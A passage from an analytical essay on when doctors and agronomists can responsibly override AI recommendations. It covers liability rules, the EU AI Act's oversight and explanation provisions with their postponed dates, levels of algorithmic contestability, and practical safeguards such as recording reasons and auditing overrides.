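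The penalties were modest. Every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to regard even the least popular decision as one a careful doctor could have made. But a doctor who rejects the AI's advice is in the best position when they can point to standard care, and for a rare disease there may be no clear standard, or the doctor may not know it.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

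Ashoo reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy in 2024 that makes the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and any resulting harm. A doctor's formal power to override software can also help its developer avoid liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

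In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It wants vendors to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product.

The proposal, as Bettelheim describes it, would protect a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation. This would be fairer to a doctor who had no means of noticing the error, but it could also encourage deference. A doctor who overrides a correct recommendation has caused the harm personally and would probably remain liable, so following the system would become safer while overriding it stayed as risky as before. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by also protecting doctors who override a system for good,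 documented reasons.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

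Article 86 lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. They can do so if the organisation used a high-risk system to make the decision and it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, so it excludes a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is a regulated medical device. An app for vine diseases is probably not high-risk at all, so agronomists can't expect help from any of these articles.

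The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date |

The general date seems to apply to Article 86 because the amending regulation doesn't list that article among the postponed provisions. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For medical devices,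 the European Commission may limit Article 14 and related requirements where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

A hospital could formally meet much of what the Act requires with a training course and a "reject" button. The Act sets no minimum time for considering a recommendation, although a doctor with two minutes per patient can't check it as thoroughly as one with ten. It requires that users can interpret the output, but not that they have evidence from outside the system, such as a second test. It also requires "authority", but doesn't forbid an employer from questioning every override while never questioning an acceptance.

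Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A useful standard for oversight would require developers to test whether users do reject wrong advice, for example by measuring RSR, not just whether they can. Making users aware of automation bias may not help much by itself, since even the trained physicians in Lahore did worse with flawed advice.

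The 2026 amendments also weakened the Act's general training requirement. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What counts as grounds for a challenge

A right to an explanation helps someone challenge a decision only if the explanation can show that the decision was wrong. The table lists, from strongest to weakest, the four levels of contestability in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, with the evidence that can establish each.

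| Level | What the challenger shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the facts | Overruling evidence that the system neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the person's data warrant | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The system decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
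| Somewhere inaccuracy | The system's estimate is off for some similar case | Feature importance that conflicts with common sense |

The two upper levels differ because a sound decision can turn out badly. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an applicant with data *x* will repay a loan, and let τ be the bank's threshold. Lending is epistemically correct if *p*(*x*) > τ. If the threshold is 80% and the applicant's probability is 85%, the bank should lend. If the applicant then loses their job and defaults, the decision was normatively incorrect, even though the bank judged the available information properly.

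Explanations reach only the two lower levels because they describe how a model responds to changes in a case. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have accepted an almost identical person who earned $10 more. If two people this similar deserve the same answer, the bank must be wrong about one of them, but the approval might be the mistake and the rejection correct.

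Disagreement among models is stronger evidence. When two equally accurate models disagree on yes-or-no cases, each is right only half the time, as with an expert and a system of equal accuracy. A bank that relied on one of them in such a case would have trouble defending its choice, even if both models were 95% accurate overall. In an unusual case, though, one model may be more reliable than the other even if their average accuracy is the same.

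*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* comes to a similar conclusion by comparing three uses of an explanation. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all, and the developers and the organisation must show that the model is reliable. Recourse helps a person get a better decision next time. Contestability is about revoking a past decision, and the affected person has to find the error. Counterfactuals suit recourse, but they are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

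For example, suppose an applicant earns $50,000, but the bank has recorded $30,000 by mistake and lends only to people who earn at least $35,000. The bank explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This explanation describes the model accurately and sounds like useful advice, but the applicant may look for a better-paid job without ever suspecting the mistake.

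The paper therefore proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. If the applicant entered $50,000 and the model approved the loan, the contradiction would show that the record was wrong.

### From affected people to expert users

Doctors could use the same method. They might change a patient's age, remove an old laboratory result, and see whether the recommendation changes. This would help with a problem the American Medical Association raises, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis. To notice this problem, doctors need to see the data the system used. They can recognise that a blood test is from last year without knowing much about the disease, so this is one of the more practical checks in an unfamiliar case.

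The stronger kinds of evidence apply here too. An expert can overrule the system based on a biopsy or a laboratory test on a vine leaf, and a second model can show that the case is disputed.

The standard of proof is different, however. A rejected applicant needs enough evidence to make a bank reverse its decision, while an expert user can act before a decision is made and often needs only enough doubt to justify another test. The weak levels of contestability are therefore more useful to professionals than to the people affected by their decisions.

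Liability can reduce this advantage. In both the United States and Germany, the patient generally bears the burden of proof in a malpractice case. But the mock jurors seem to have expected a good reason for dismissing a correct alarm, and a doctor who acted on a justified doubt may have no record of it years later.

### What a workable override needs

To override a system responsibly, a professional needs the data behind the recommendation, the system's record on similar cases, and a way to get independent information, such as a test or a visit to the vineyard. They also need time to use these. By scheduling two minutes for each scan, a department in effect ensures that its doctors will rarely disagree with the system.

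The professional should also record a reason, preferably starting with a first opinion entered before the AI's answer appears. The double-reading experiment suggests that evidence of an independent opinion may reduce blame. But tired users will accept the AI's answer if an app requires a paragraph for every override and only a click for every acceptance. The app could instead require one short sentence either way, or also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

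When the professional remains unsure, a second opinion can settle the disagreement or share responsibility for it. Like the first reader, the colleague should see the case before the AI's answer. The AI Act requires confirmation by at least two people only for certain biometric identifications, so hospitals would have to arrange second opinions themselves. They could reserve them for disagreements where a mistake would be serious and for diseases the doctor has rarely treated. A vineyard region could similarly provide an adviser for agronomists to call.

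None of this will help much if employers punish reasoned disagreement. Suppose doctors at a hospital override 100 alarms in a year and are right 95 times. If managers review only cases where a patient was harmed, they will see the five mistakes and none of the 95 patients who avoided unnecessary tests. They should therefore review a random sample of overrides and acceptances, and judge each by what the evidence warranted at the time. By that standard, a doctor who overrode the AI for good reasons but turned out to be wrong made a sound decision, as did the bank whose applicant unexpectedly lost their job, while a doctor who dismissed the alarm without looking at the scan made a bad one, even if the patient was healthy.
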